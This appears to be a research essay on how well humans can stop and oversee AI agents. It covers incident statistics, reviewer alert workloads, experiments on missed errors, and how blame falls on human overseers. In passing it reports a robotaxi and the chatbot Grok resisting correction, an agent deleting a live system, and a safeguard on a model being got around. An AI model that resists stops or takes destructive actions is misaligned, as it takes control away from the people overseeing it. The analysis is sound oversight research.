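In 30 of the 35 cases where a stop was possible but absent for an agentic system, the system lacked the technical means. This supports requiring companies to build a way to stop their agents before giving officials the power to order its use. But the sample is small, and 23 of the 30 cases involved vehicles or robots. Only six involved software agents, so the figures are weak evidence about agents like the workshop's.

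The most common outcome for agentic systems was that a way to stop the system existed but nobody used it, which happened in 47 of the 82 unstopped incidents. Neither better technology nor a new law would necessarily have helped in those cases. The count is uncertain because the two models' answers often differed on whether a stop had really been available, and Perez's default answer was that it had.

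Agentic systems were also stopped more often, in 32 per cent of incidents compared with 18 per cent for non-agentic systems. The difference remained after allowing for the type of harm. Perez says the data cannot show whether this is because institutions are warier of autonomous systems or because those systems are more dangerous.

### How reliable the figures are

Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two models gave the same answer on whether AI was central to the harm in 91 per cent of cases, on what had stopped the system in 80 per cent, and on whether a stop was feasible in 60 per cent. On a scale that corrects for chance agreement, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the scores were 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32. This scale tends to understate agreement when most cases fall into one category, as they do here, but the feasibility results are clearly the weakest.

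Two models can also make the same mistake. Perez deliberately chose 24 difficult incidents on which the models had agreed, rechecked them, and changed the classification of five. The headline figure still seems fairly robust, because 83 per cent of the 677 incidents that both models classified identically throughout had no stop.

The finding that legal authority was usually missing is less secure, because it depends heavily on one rule. Perez told the models to classify deepfakes and other AI-generated content spread through online platforms as a legal gap, reasoning that the main thing missing was a duty to take the material down. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. If the main obstacle is instead that platforms cannot reliably detect such content, those cases could be counted as technical, and the legal share would fall from 80 to about 41 per cent. Perez's own test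 reclassified only the 78 cases where the models had disagreed and the rule was used to decide, which lowered the share to 68 per cent.

The most important limit is that the database catalogues things that went wrong. If the bookkeeper refuses to pay a false invoice, no journalist will write about it. Suppose agents began 1,000 harmful actions and people stopped 900 in time. If the database recorded one in ten of the completed harms but only one in a hundred of the prevented ones, it would contain ten unstopped cases and nine stopped ones. People would appear to have stopped about half of the harmful actions when they had stopped 90 per cent.

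Harms that nobody noticed, and so nobody stopped, are also missing. The 80 per cent figure therefore describes only harms that became public, and does not measure how often human oversight fails. The database contained only two cases of a system resisting a stop: a driverless taxi that pulled away from a police officer, and the chatbot Grok, which kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite attempts to correct it. Both date from before the summer of 2026.

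### Two stops in the summer of 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public three days earlier. The company had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

The company had the technical means to stop the models, and the government claimed the authority to order a stop. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The letter, which the government has not published, was an export-control order, not one made under a power designed for stopping AI. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called it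 an escalation in the use of export controls.

The two sides disagreed about the evidence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that somebody had found a way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's help with cyberattacks. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and said it had revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that withdrawing every model with such a weakness would halt nearly all new releases in the industry.

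Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion, and nobody outside could check it against the government's evidence. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, through a transparent, fair process that is set out in law and based on technical facts. Access returned in stages and was fully restored on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a filter to block that method. This resembled the return of the 737 MAX, except that no published rule had set the conditions in advance.

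In the July intrusion, Hugging Face could see from activity on its own systems that something was wrong. It could stop the break-in without anyone's permission, but it had no control over the agents. OpenAI could have shut them down at any time but did not yet know they were responsible. No public authority ordered either company to act.

The AI Kill Switch Act might have improved the process in June, because it would have given Anthropic a defined way to challenge the order. It would have been less useful in July, because officials cannot order a developer to stop its agents until they know who the developer is. Perez proposes a broader emergency power that would also cover cloud companies and the services that connect agents to their tools. Each order would have to give reasons, expire after a short time unless renewed, and say what must happen before the system can restart. A cloud company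 could sometimes cut off an agent without knowing who had built it, but officials would still first have to trace the agent's activity to that company.

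## How well do people catch errors when they watch only for exceptions?

Perez found agentic incidents that nobody had stopped. In most of them, people had a way to stop the agent but did not use it. An overseer presses stop only if she notices a problem, and monitoring by exception makes problems harder to notice because she sees only the cases that a filter flags or that happen to catch her eye.

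### Why watching is harder than doing

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms, explains that engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which is mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. People are poor at watching, and years of only watching make them worse at taking over. Mitchell and colleagues apply this argument to AI agents in their August 2026 position paper and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer".

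Attention fades when little happens on a display. Bainbridge cited laboratory research in which even highly motivated people could not watch such a display effectively for more than about half an hour. Rare errors are also easier to miss. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did.

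Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it, can mislead even an attentive person. The workshop's bookkeeper might see that the timber supplier's account number is new and assume the agent has already checked it. Mitchell and colleagues add that people agree with an AI system more readily if they see its recommendation before forming their own view.

An overseer also loses situational awareness, her understanding of what the system is doing and what state it has reached. A bookkeeper who pays every bill herself knows that the timber supplier phoned on Tuesday about a late delivery. If she sees only alerts, she has to piece together such details from the agent's records. That takes time, and Bainbridge pointed out that operators of industrial plants usually have to take over when the plant is already behaving abnormally.

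Skills fade more slowly. Bainbridge noticed that the operators of her day had learned by running plants by hand, experience their successors would lack. Mitchell and colleagues cite early research linking heavy AI use to weaker critical thinking. To the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, they reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent acts as the person struggles to follow. That is a reason to expect people to adapt more slowly, but it does not show that they will fail to. Some of the evidence also comes from tasks like essay writing, which is quite different from approving payments.

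In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that agents which nearly always work can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people grow complacent. From fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, they conclude that an overseer needs to know the system's limits, see what it does, have real control over it and be able to intervene in time. A stop button meets only some of these needs.

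### What a reviewer can do with 58 alerts

Suppose a wholesaler's agent takes 1,000 actions a day, such as paying bills and answering suppliers, and 10 of them are wrong. A filter flags 90 per cent of the wrong actions and 5 per cent of the correct ones, which produces 9 real alerts and about 49 false ones. A reviewer who recognises 80 per cent of the real alerts stops about 7 errors. She approves the other 2 by mistake, and she never sees the 1 error that the filter missed.

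If she does nothing else for eight hours, she has about 8 minutes for each alert. The table shows what happens when the workload, the agent or the filter changes, assuming that she still recognises 80 per cent of the errors she sees.

| Situation | Alerts a day | Real alerts | Time for each | Errors stopped | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 actions, 10 wrong | 58 | 9 | 8 minutes | 7.2 | 2.8 |
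| 10,000 actions, 100 wrong | 585 | 90 | 49 seconds | 72 | 28 |
| Better agent: 1,000 actions, 1 wrong | 51 | 0.9 | 9 minutes | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Fewer false alarms: filter flags 1% of correct actions | 19 | 9 | 25 minutes | 7.2 | 2.8 |
| More sensitive filter: flags 99% of wrong actions and 20% of correct ones | 208 | 9.9 | 2.3 minutes | 7.9 | 2.1 |

The reviewer's 80 per cent success rate is the least certain figure here. At 10,000 actions a day, she has 49 seconds to open an invoice, find the order and compare the account numbers. If she recognises only 40 per cent of the real errors sent to her, she stops 36 and 64 get through. The more sensitive filter sends her almost every error, but if the extra alerts reduce her success rate below about 73 per cent, she stops fewer errors than she would with the original filter at 80 per cent.

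In the first situation, about 85 per cent of alerts are false, so approving is usually correct. When the agent improves and makes only one error a day, about 98 per cent are false. Far fewer errors get through, but the reviewer now spends her day approving correct actions, an example of Bainbridge's irony. She has roughly one real error to find among 51 alerts.

A system's ability to select cases for review can matter as much as its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76 per cent reliability, one needed humans to review 39.2 per cent of its work and the other only 29.6 per cent. The second system may have been better at identifying which of its own answers were doubtful.

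*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents produce more work than people can review. It warns that saturation can begin long before any failure goes unnoticed. The wholesaler's records would show a person approving every flagged payment, whether or not she had read the invoices.

### When officials could overrule a score

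Governments relied on human reviewers well before AI agents existed. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. Green argued that such policies can make flawed algorithms seem legitimate, and proposed that public bodies be required to show evidence that human oversight works before adopting an algorithm.

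Reviewers also bring their own biases. When judges in Kentucky decide whether to release defendants before trial, they receive a risk score and a recommendation, which they can override. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found that judges were more likely to override a recommendation of release without money bail for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores.

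In a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair or a biased AI. The professionals followed the advice in 55 per cent of cases, whether or not the AI was biased, so human review did not filter out the discriminatory recommendations.

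These professionals were willing to override the AI, but their overrides were not reliably right. An early summary by EU Policy Lab (2024), a team at the Commission, said that they "largely ignored AI advice". The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, and some participants rejected its suggestions in favour of their own discriminatory preferences. EU Policy Lab (2025) later concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

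A reviewer's errors are also hard to measure when people disagree about the right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of an employer whose idea of fair hiring differs from that of the software's provider. Unless someone settles which standard applies, nobody can tell whether the employer's reviewer showed automation bias or made a reasonable choice. It is easier to tell whether a reviewer missed a false invoice, because whether the account belongs to the supplier is a matter of fact.

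Human review can work, however. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, where a tool gave staff a risk score for each case. A technical fault caused the tool to display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They also had information from the calls, which gave them an independent basis for doubting the score that someone who sees only an agent's alerts often lacks.

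*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people and AI working together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. But where people alone were better than the AI, the combination tended to outperform both. An overseer is therefore most likely to help if she knows something the agent does not, such as what the supplier said on the phone.

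### Checking an agent's work

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74 per cent of which relied mainly on people to evaluate their work. Experiments in 2026 began to measure how well people do this.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew Python to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it had an obvious fault that made an automatic check fail. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which broke one of the requirements but still passed the check. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions.

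Participants fixed 28 (39 per cent) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. Most participants who missed a defect had tried to check the code.

| How far the participant got | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic check alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example supplied | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but the wrong one | 5 |
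| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed it after a targeted test | 26 |
| Fixed it another way | 2 |

One task was to calculate a customer's balance from charges, refunds and cancellations, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Even with a stop button or approval prompt, the participant would still have to think of refunds as a possible source of error.

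People rarely knew when they had missed a defect, and in 79 per cent of those cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Success was linked to skill in Python but had no clear link to how often someone used AI agents. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent, although the groups had only six and seven people. Participants spent about 11 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and about 6 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The wholesaler's reviewer, with 49 seconds for each alert, would have little chance of checking that carefully.

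An obvious failure may make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed half of the silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it is weak evidence, but it fits what Passi and Singh say about complacency.

This experiment did not test rare errors. Four of the six tasks contained faulty code, so participants had far more reason to be suspicious than someone watching an agent that is right 99 per cent of the time. On the other hand, some participants said they had made less effort because nothing important depended on the result. The defects also varied in difficulty. Participants fixed 75 per cent in one task and 8 per cent in another, so 39 per cent is not a general rate for human reviewers.

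Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied an agent that uses a web browser. In one exercise, 12 employees of a large technology firm asked it how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 final answers were wrong. In six cases the agent could not find the child's ticket price and guessed it, and only three people noticed. One participant saw that the agent was not using the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

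### When there is no error to catch

An agent can also influence choices that have no single right answer. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts used the company's agent, Claude Code, for a realistic statistical analysis. The full paper, *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports that the analysts had to make four decisions about method and then recommend whether to expand or end a policy.

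Each decision had two defensible options. A coin flip determined which one the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. The analysts did not know about the coin flip. On the four decisions about method, they chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time; 50 per cent would have meant that the agent had no influence.

Neither option was an error, so this does not mean that experts miss 86 per cent of errors. An analyst with no strong preference could reasonably accept a good argument. But the agent's preference also affected analysts who had already taken a side, changing their chance of switching by 53 percentage points.

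When the analysts explained their choices afterwards, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. If an auditor later asked them who had made the decisions, the answer might therefore be sincere but misleading. The agent's preference for one final recommendation had a smaller, statistically non-significant effect, but its randomly assigned preferences on method were enough to predict 82 per cent of the recommendations.

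Laboratory results like these may not carry over to ordinary work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu note in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) that most oversight experiments use artificial checking tasks, and that research on how people oversee AI in real workplaces is only beginning. Mitchell and colleagues report that the developers in that study often assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants took the same shortcut.

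### Better alerts and better displays

The most obvious remedy is to reduce false alarms. If the wholesaler's filter flagged 1 per cent of correct actions instead of 5 per cent, the time available for each alert would triple, and nearly half the alerts would point to real errors. But the filter must still catch as many errors as before, and it may miss a new kind of fraud that resembles ordinary activity.

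The evidence on whether clearer information also helps is discouraging. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant steps. Twelve people each judged eight completed tasks, half with this display and half with a standard one. Half of the agent's answers were wrong.

Accuracy rose only from 73 to 77 per cent with the new display. The detailed figures imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the small gain came from rejecting fewer correct ones. They found errors about 40 seconds faster with the new display. But when they missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the standard one. Some green ticks beside the requirements repeated the agent's own mistaken claims, which may have reassured people. Twelve people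 are too few to rule out a useful benefit, but a company should test a new display with real errors before relying on it.

The evidence for feedback is somewhat better. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants which of their solutions had failed. Participants then fixed 51 per cent of the silent defects in the second round, up from 28 per cent in the first. They checked about as often as before and their confidence hardly changed, but their tests were more relevant and they interpreted the results better. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, or from participants realising that the researchers were planting defects.

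### Planted errors, rotation and second reviewers

Reviewers can get feedback only if somebody knows which actions were wrong, and a company usually discovers only some of the errors its reviewers missed. Mitchell and colleagues therefore suggest planting known errors in an agent's output. If the wholesaler adds five false invoices a day to the alerts, it has 100 test cases after 20 working days. A reviewer who catches 80 of them has an estimated success rate of 80 per cent, give or take about 8 points. Airport security does the same by adding images of weapons to X-rays of luggage.

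Planted errors can also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare. However, they add to the workload, and the harness must ensure that an approved test invoice is never paid. A reviewer might also learn to recognise the tests instead of the fraud. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge employees' performance rather than to improve oversight.

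Mitchell and colleagues also recommend breaks, and rotating people between tasks or between working with and without AI. If attention begins to fail after about half an hour, shorter sessions should help, and doing some of the work by hand maintains people's skills. But rotation can reduce situational awareness, because a reviewer who has just taken over does not know what happened earlier unless colleagues hand over properly. The furniture workshop has only one bookkeeper, so it cannot rotate her, but she could pay a few bills herself each week.

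A second reviewer helps most if she works independently. Suppose two people each catch 80 per cent of the 9 flagged errors a day, and whether one misses an error doesn't affect whether the other does. Together they would catch 96 per cent, or 8.6 errors instead of 7.2. If the second reviewer knows that her colleague has approved a payment, and so catches only a quarter of the errors he missed, the total falls to about 7.7. The company would then be paying for twice as much review to stop one extra error every two days. Hiding the first decision from the second reviewer costs little and should preserve more of the benefit.

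Mitchell and colleagues also suggest having people record their own judgement before they see the agent's. This should reduce the influence of the agent's recommendation, and it leaves evidence of whether the person changed her mind. It may not be enough, since analysts in the Anthropic trial who had already taken a side often switched. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that people may also dislike systems that make them think harder before accepting an answer.

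Some of these measures are easier to justify than others, but none is supported by strong evidence from AI agents in actual use. Mitchell and colleagues propose combining several, partly because breaks, planted errors and audits still work when a reviewer's judgement is failing.

### Using AI to help the reviewer

A second AI system could screen the alerts first. Suppose it dismisses 80 per cent of the wholesaler's false alarms but also 10 per cent of the real ones. The reviewer's 58 alerts fall to about 18, which gives her 27 minutes for each. But only about 8 of the day's 10 errors now reach her. To stop as many as before, she has to recognise 89 per cent of those, up from 80 per cent. She might manage that with three times as long for each alert, but if she doesn't, more errors will get through than before.

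An AI reviewer does not get bored, but it may miss the same errors as the agent, such as a forged invoice, especially if both use the same language model. Asking the agent to check its own work is weaker still, and some of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants missed defects after doing so. A check that relies on different information is safer, such as a rule that compares every account number with a list the supplier confirmed by phone.

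None of the measures so far deals with the one error a day that the wholesaler's filter does not flag. Checking 50 of the 941 unflagged actions at random gives only about a 5 per cent chance of finding that day's error. But over 100 working days, these checks would find about five such errors, and the company could look for what they have in common.

Gaube and colleagues include this kind of work in their framework for effective oversight. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and divide it into layers. A person corrects single actions in real time. Others look for patterns over days or weeks and change the system, and compliance staff check that the system meets legal and contractual duties. For example, if most of the unflagged errors came from one supplier's new invoice format, an engineer could correct how the agent reads that format, and the daily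 reviewer would no longer have to catch those errors.

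## Who has been blamed when the human was only monitoring?

If the wholesaler's reviewer approves a forged invoice, the record will show her name beside the payment, but probably not how many alerts she had that day or who decided that one reviewer was enough.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although she had only limited control over the system. Blaming her protects the technology's reputation. Matthias's responsibility gap arises when nobody can fairly be blamed, whereas in a moral crumple zone people blame the person closest to the accident and overlook those who designed or managed the system.

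### Pilots and their autopilots

The idea grew out of *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (Elish and Hwang, 2015), a history of aviation. Elish and Hwang found that liability mostly stayed with pilots and airlines as autopilots took over more of the flying. They had expected more of it to shift to the companies that designed the autopilots.

A US regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft, and courts have consistently upheld it. Pilots could be at fault for using an autopilot wrongly or for not using it. In *Klein v. United States* (1975), a small plane crashed in the turbulence behind a jet. The court blamed the pilot for not switching on the autopilot, which would have corrected for the turbulence. In *Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta* (1962), the plaintiff argued that a crew had turned off the autopilot by accident because its switch had no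 guard. The suit against the manufacturer failed, partly because the equipment manual warned of that danger.

Certification rules require an autopilot to leave the pilot three seconds to begin correcting a malfunction while climbing, cruising or descending, and one second during manoeuvres and approach. Elish and Hwang knew of no studies supporting those times. Elish explains that an autopilot that meets this standard is officially working correctly, so only the pilot can have failed if the handover goes wrong.

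Elish and Hwang call the operator a "liability sponge" because the operator takes on liability for actions that many people and machines shared. In most of the court cases they discuss, however, the defendant was the airline. Manufacturers also lost when there was good evidence of a defect, as in a case against Piper Aircraft, though such evidence rarely survives a crash. Accident reports blamed the pilots, but their employers usually paid the compensation. Elish acknowledges that automation has made flying much safer overall.

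Critics make a similar charge against laws that require human oversight. Green argued that such rules let public bodies and software companies avoid accountability for their algorithms. Mitchell and colleagues add that users now bear almost all of the burden of overseeing AI agents but have almost none of the tools they need to do it well.

This charge applies only partly to the EU's AI Act, because the Act fines providers and deployers, not the employee who monitors the system. But its oversight duties don't stop an employer from dismissing that employee after an accident, or a provider from arguing that she should have caught the error.

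### Three accidents, and one operator who escaped blame

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, a valve jammed open and cooling water drained from the reactor. Operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and part of the core melted. A Los Angeles Times headline soon read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The operators had made a serious mistake, but the control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level. They inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident but kept the reactor running.

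Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected, leaving the pilots in control. One of them raised the nose when he needed to lower it. At the steepest angles, the computer treated the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot began to correct the angle, the warning sounded again. Airbus had already begun replacing that type of sensor, but not yet on this plane. American news reports nevertheless led with the pilots' errors.

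In both accidents, the operators' actions made matters worse. Elish herself writes that the Air France pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover. A person in a moral crumple zone can therefore be partly at fault. The complaint is that blaming that person draws attention away from everyone else's mistakes.

Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. Because of a software error, the machine delivered a dose but indicated that it had not, so technicians gave more. Patients and their families sued the manufacturer, and a New York Times headline blamed a "Computer Mistake". The technicians could have learned of the fault only from patients' reports of pain. The public also did not hear of the accidents for nearly two years, and by then investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer.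 In Elish's other two cases, journalists had to explain within days what had happened, and the operators' actions were the easiest part to describe.

### The safety driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. The most detailed account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

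| Seconds before impact | The car | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects an object, but never identifies it as a pedestrian | Has just looked down |
| 3.9 | Leaves a bend; an attentive driver would now normally see Herzberg | Looking down |
| 2.0 | Last moment at which full braking would stop it in time | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises that a crash is imminent, but holds back its brakes for one second | Looking down |
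| About 1 | Still holding back its brakes | Looks up |
| 0.02 | Travelling at 39 mph | Starts to steer left |

Vasquez had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, once for 26.5 seconds at a stretch. Records showed that the phone was streaming a television programme throughout. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but its data did not support this. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023), her lawyers later said she had been looking at work messages on a second phone, and that the phone playing the programme was on the passenger seat.

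The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. But the table also shows that the car detected the emergency too late to stop in time, even with full braking. To prevent the collision, the driver had to be watching the road already rather than relying on the car to warn her of danger.

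Uber had made the crash harder to prevent. Five months earlier, it had removed the second employee from its test cars, partly so that it could run more of them. It had also designed its software not to brake hard when doing so would soften a crash but not prevent it. And it had turned off Volvo's emergency braking while its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere. In Volvo's simulations, its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing causes, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. The agency does not assign legal fault, and the law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages.

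Polk, a prosecutor from another county, decided whether to charge Uber, because the local office had previously worked with the company. In her letter, she found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber but gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). She recommended more analysis of what the person in the driver's seat should have seen. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had settled with Herzberg's family.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. She also had to pay restitution, according to Armstrong & Getty's *Backup Driver Of Self-Driving Uber Pleads Guilty In Pedestrian Death Case* (2023).

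At the sentencing, NHPR reports, a prosecutor said that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road. In fact, after Uber removed the second employee, the driver also had to record unusual events on the tablet, which sometimes meant looking away. But Vasquez was not recording an event when the car hit Herzberg.

The Tempe case supports only part of Elish's argument. Vasquez had no control over the software or the staffing, but she could have watched the road, and Uber's rules forbade her to use a phone. It was reasonable to hold her responsible for her inattention. The case looks more like a moral crumple zone when one compares her treatment with Uber's, because both contributed to the death but only she has a criminal conviction.

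### A divided verdict and a chatbot's promise

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

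McGee settled with the victims, but their case against Tesla, *Benavides v. Tesla*, went to trial in Miami. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot's design was defective and that Tesla had not given adequate warnings. In August 2025, the jury put 67 per cent of the fault on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla.

Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million. The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Tesla therefore faced a total of about $243 million, even though the driver bore most of the fault.

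凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked a federal appeals court on 9 July 2026 to overturn the verdict against Tesla, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. They argued that excessive punishment discourages useful innovation. Based on Tesla's own share of the compensation, that limit would be about $129 million.

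No one was overseeing the airline's website chatbot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada refused to pay because its policy did not allow claims after travel.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer, and that he could have found the correct rule on another page of its website, which the chatbot had linked to. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected both arguments. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that a customer had no reason to know that one part was more reliable than another. The airline had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees, and said it would comply.

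This was a small claim before a tribunal whose decisions do not bind other courts, but it is a useful comparison because no employee had checked the chatbot's answer. The airline tried to blame the software and the customer instead, and failed. If an employee had clicked "approve" on each answer, the airline would probably still have had to pay Moffatt, since employers are generally liable for their staff's mistakes at work. But it could also have disciplined the employee and called the problem human error.

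### Disputes about software agents

Courts have decided very few disputes about software agents that take actions, so most of the evidence still comes from vehicles, aircraft and chatbots. Some lawsuits involving agents don't address who pays for an agent's mistakes. In November 2025, for example, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over whether its agent, which shops for users, may enter Amazon's website.

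*Mobley v. Workday* is closer, although it concerns software that screens job applicants rather than an agent that works largely alone. Derek Mobley says that Workday's tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. Workday replied that the employers made the hiring decisions. In July 2024, a federal judge in California allowed the claim to proceed on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday, and in May 2025 she let other applicants over 40 join it. The rulings did not decide whether Workday had discriminated, but they suggest that having a human employer at the end of the process may not protect the company that built the software.

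Outside court, companies and their critics explain agents' failures very differently. After its coding agent Kiro deleted part of a live system, Amazon blamed "user error", meaning badly configured access controls, rather than AI. An essay on AIhub warns against the opposite explanation, that an agent that deletes a live system acted autonomously. It argues that this explanation hides the decisions of the people who chose the agent's permissions, designed its training and approved its use.

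Amazon at least blamed something a person could have set differently. But "user error" is too broad, because it covers both an engineer who misuses an agent and a manager who lets agents inherit engineers' permissions. Only the manager can prevent another accident of that kind.

### What experiments show about blame

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car controlled jointly by a human and a machine had killed a pedestrian. When only one had made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both had made errors, participants blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have. Both made errors in the Tempe crash, where the car failed to recognise a pedestrian and the driver failed to look.

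The option to override an AI system can increase the blame a person receives, even if they could not have used it. Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024), in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, found that people like having the option to take control from an AI system, even when it costs more and the AI works more efficiently. But when the system made a mistake, observers blamed the human more if that option existed, even when the human had no time or ability to take over. Participants seemed to find it easier to imagine the human preventing the harm, and so to see the human as one of its causes.

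In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (Beckers, Siebert and colleagues, 2022), participants recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash, but still blamed the driver most. Explaining how difficult oversight is may therefore not be enough to protect the overseer from blame.

All three studies used hypothetical cases, mostly about cars, and measured moral judgements rather than legal verdicts. People may also blame an agent's user less when she is the victim, like the customers whom few respondents blamed in the Consumer Reports survey. The wholesaler's reviewer is in a worse position than those customers because the money belongs to someone else and she has a "reject" button.

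### When the overseer is at fault

People can use the idea of a moral crumple zone to excuse too much. If overseers never faced blame, careless ones would have less reason to watch. Suppose the wholesaler's reviewer has eight minutes for each alert but skims them so that she can go home early, and stops four errors a day instead of seven. She is to blame for the three extra losses, and the prospect of a reprimand might prevent them. If she has only 49 seconds for each alert, threatening her with a reprimand will achieve much less.

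Blame also deters people only if they expect someone to notice their lapses. The NTSB found that Uber had cameras facing its drivers but rarely reviewed the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber still identified 18 drivers who had broken its phone rule, and it fired nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash, and she had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

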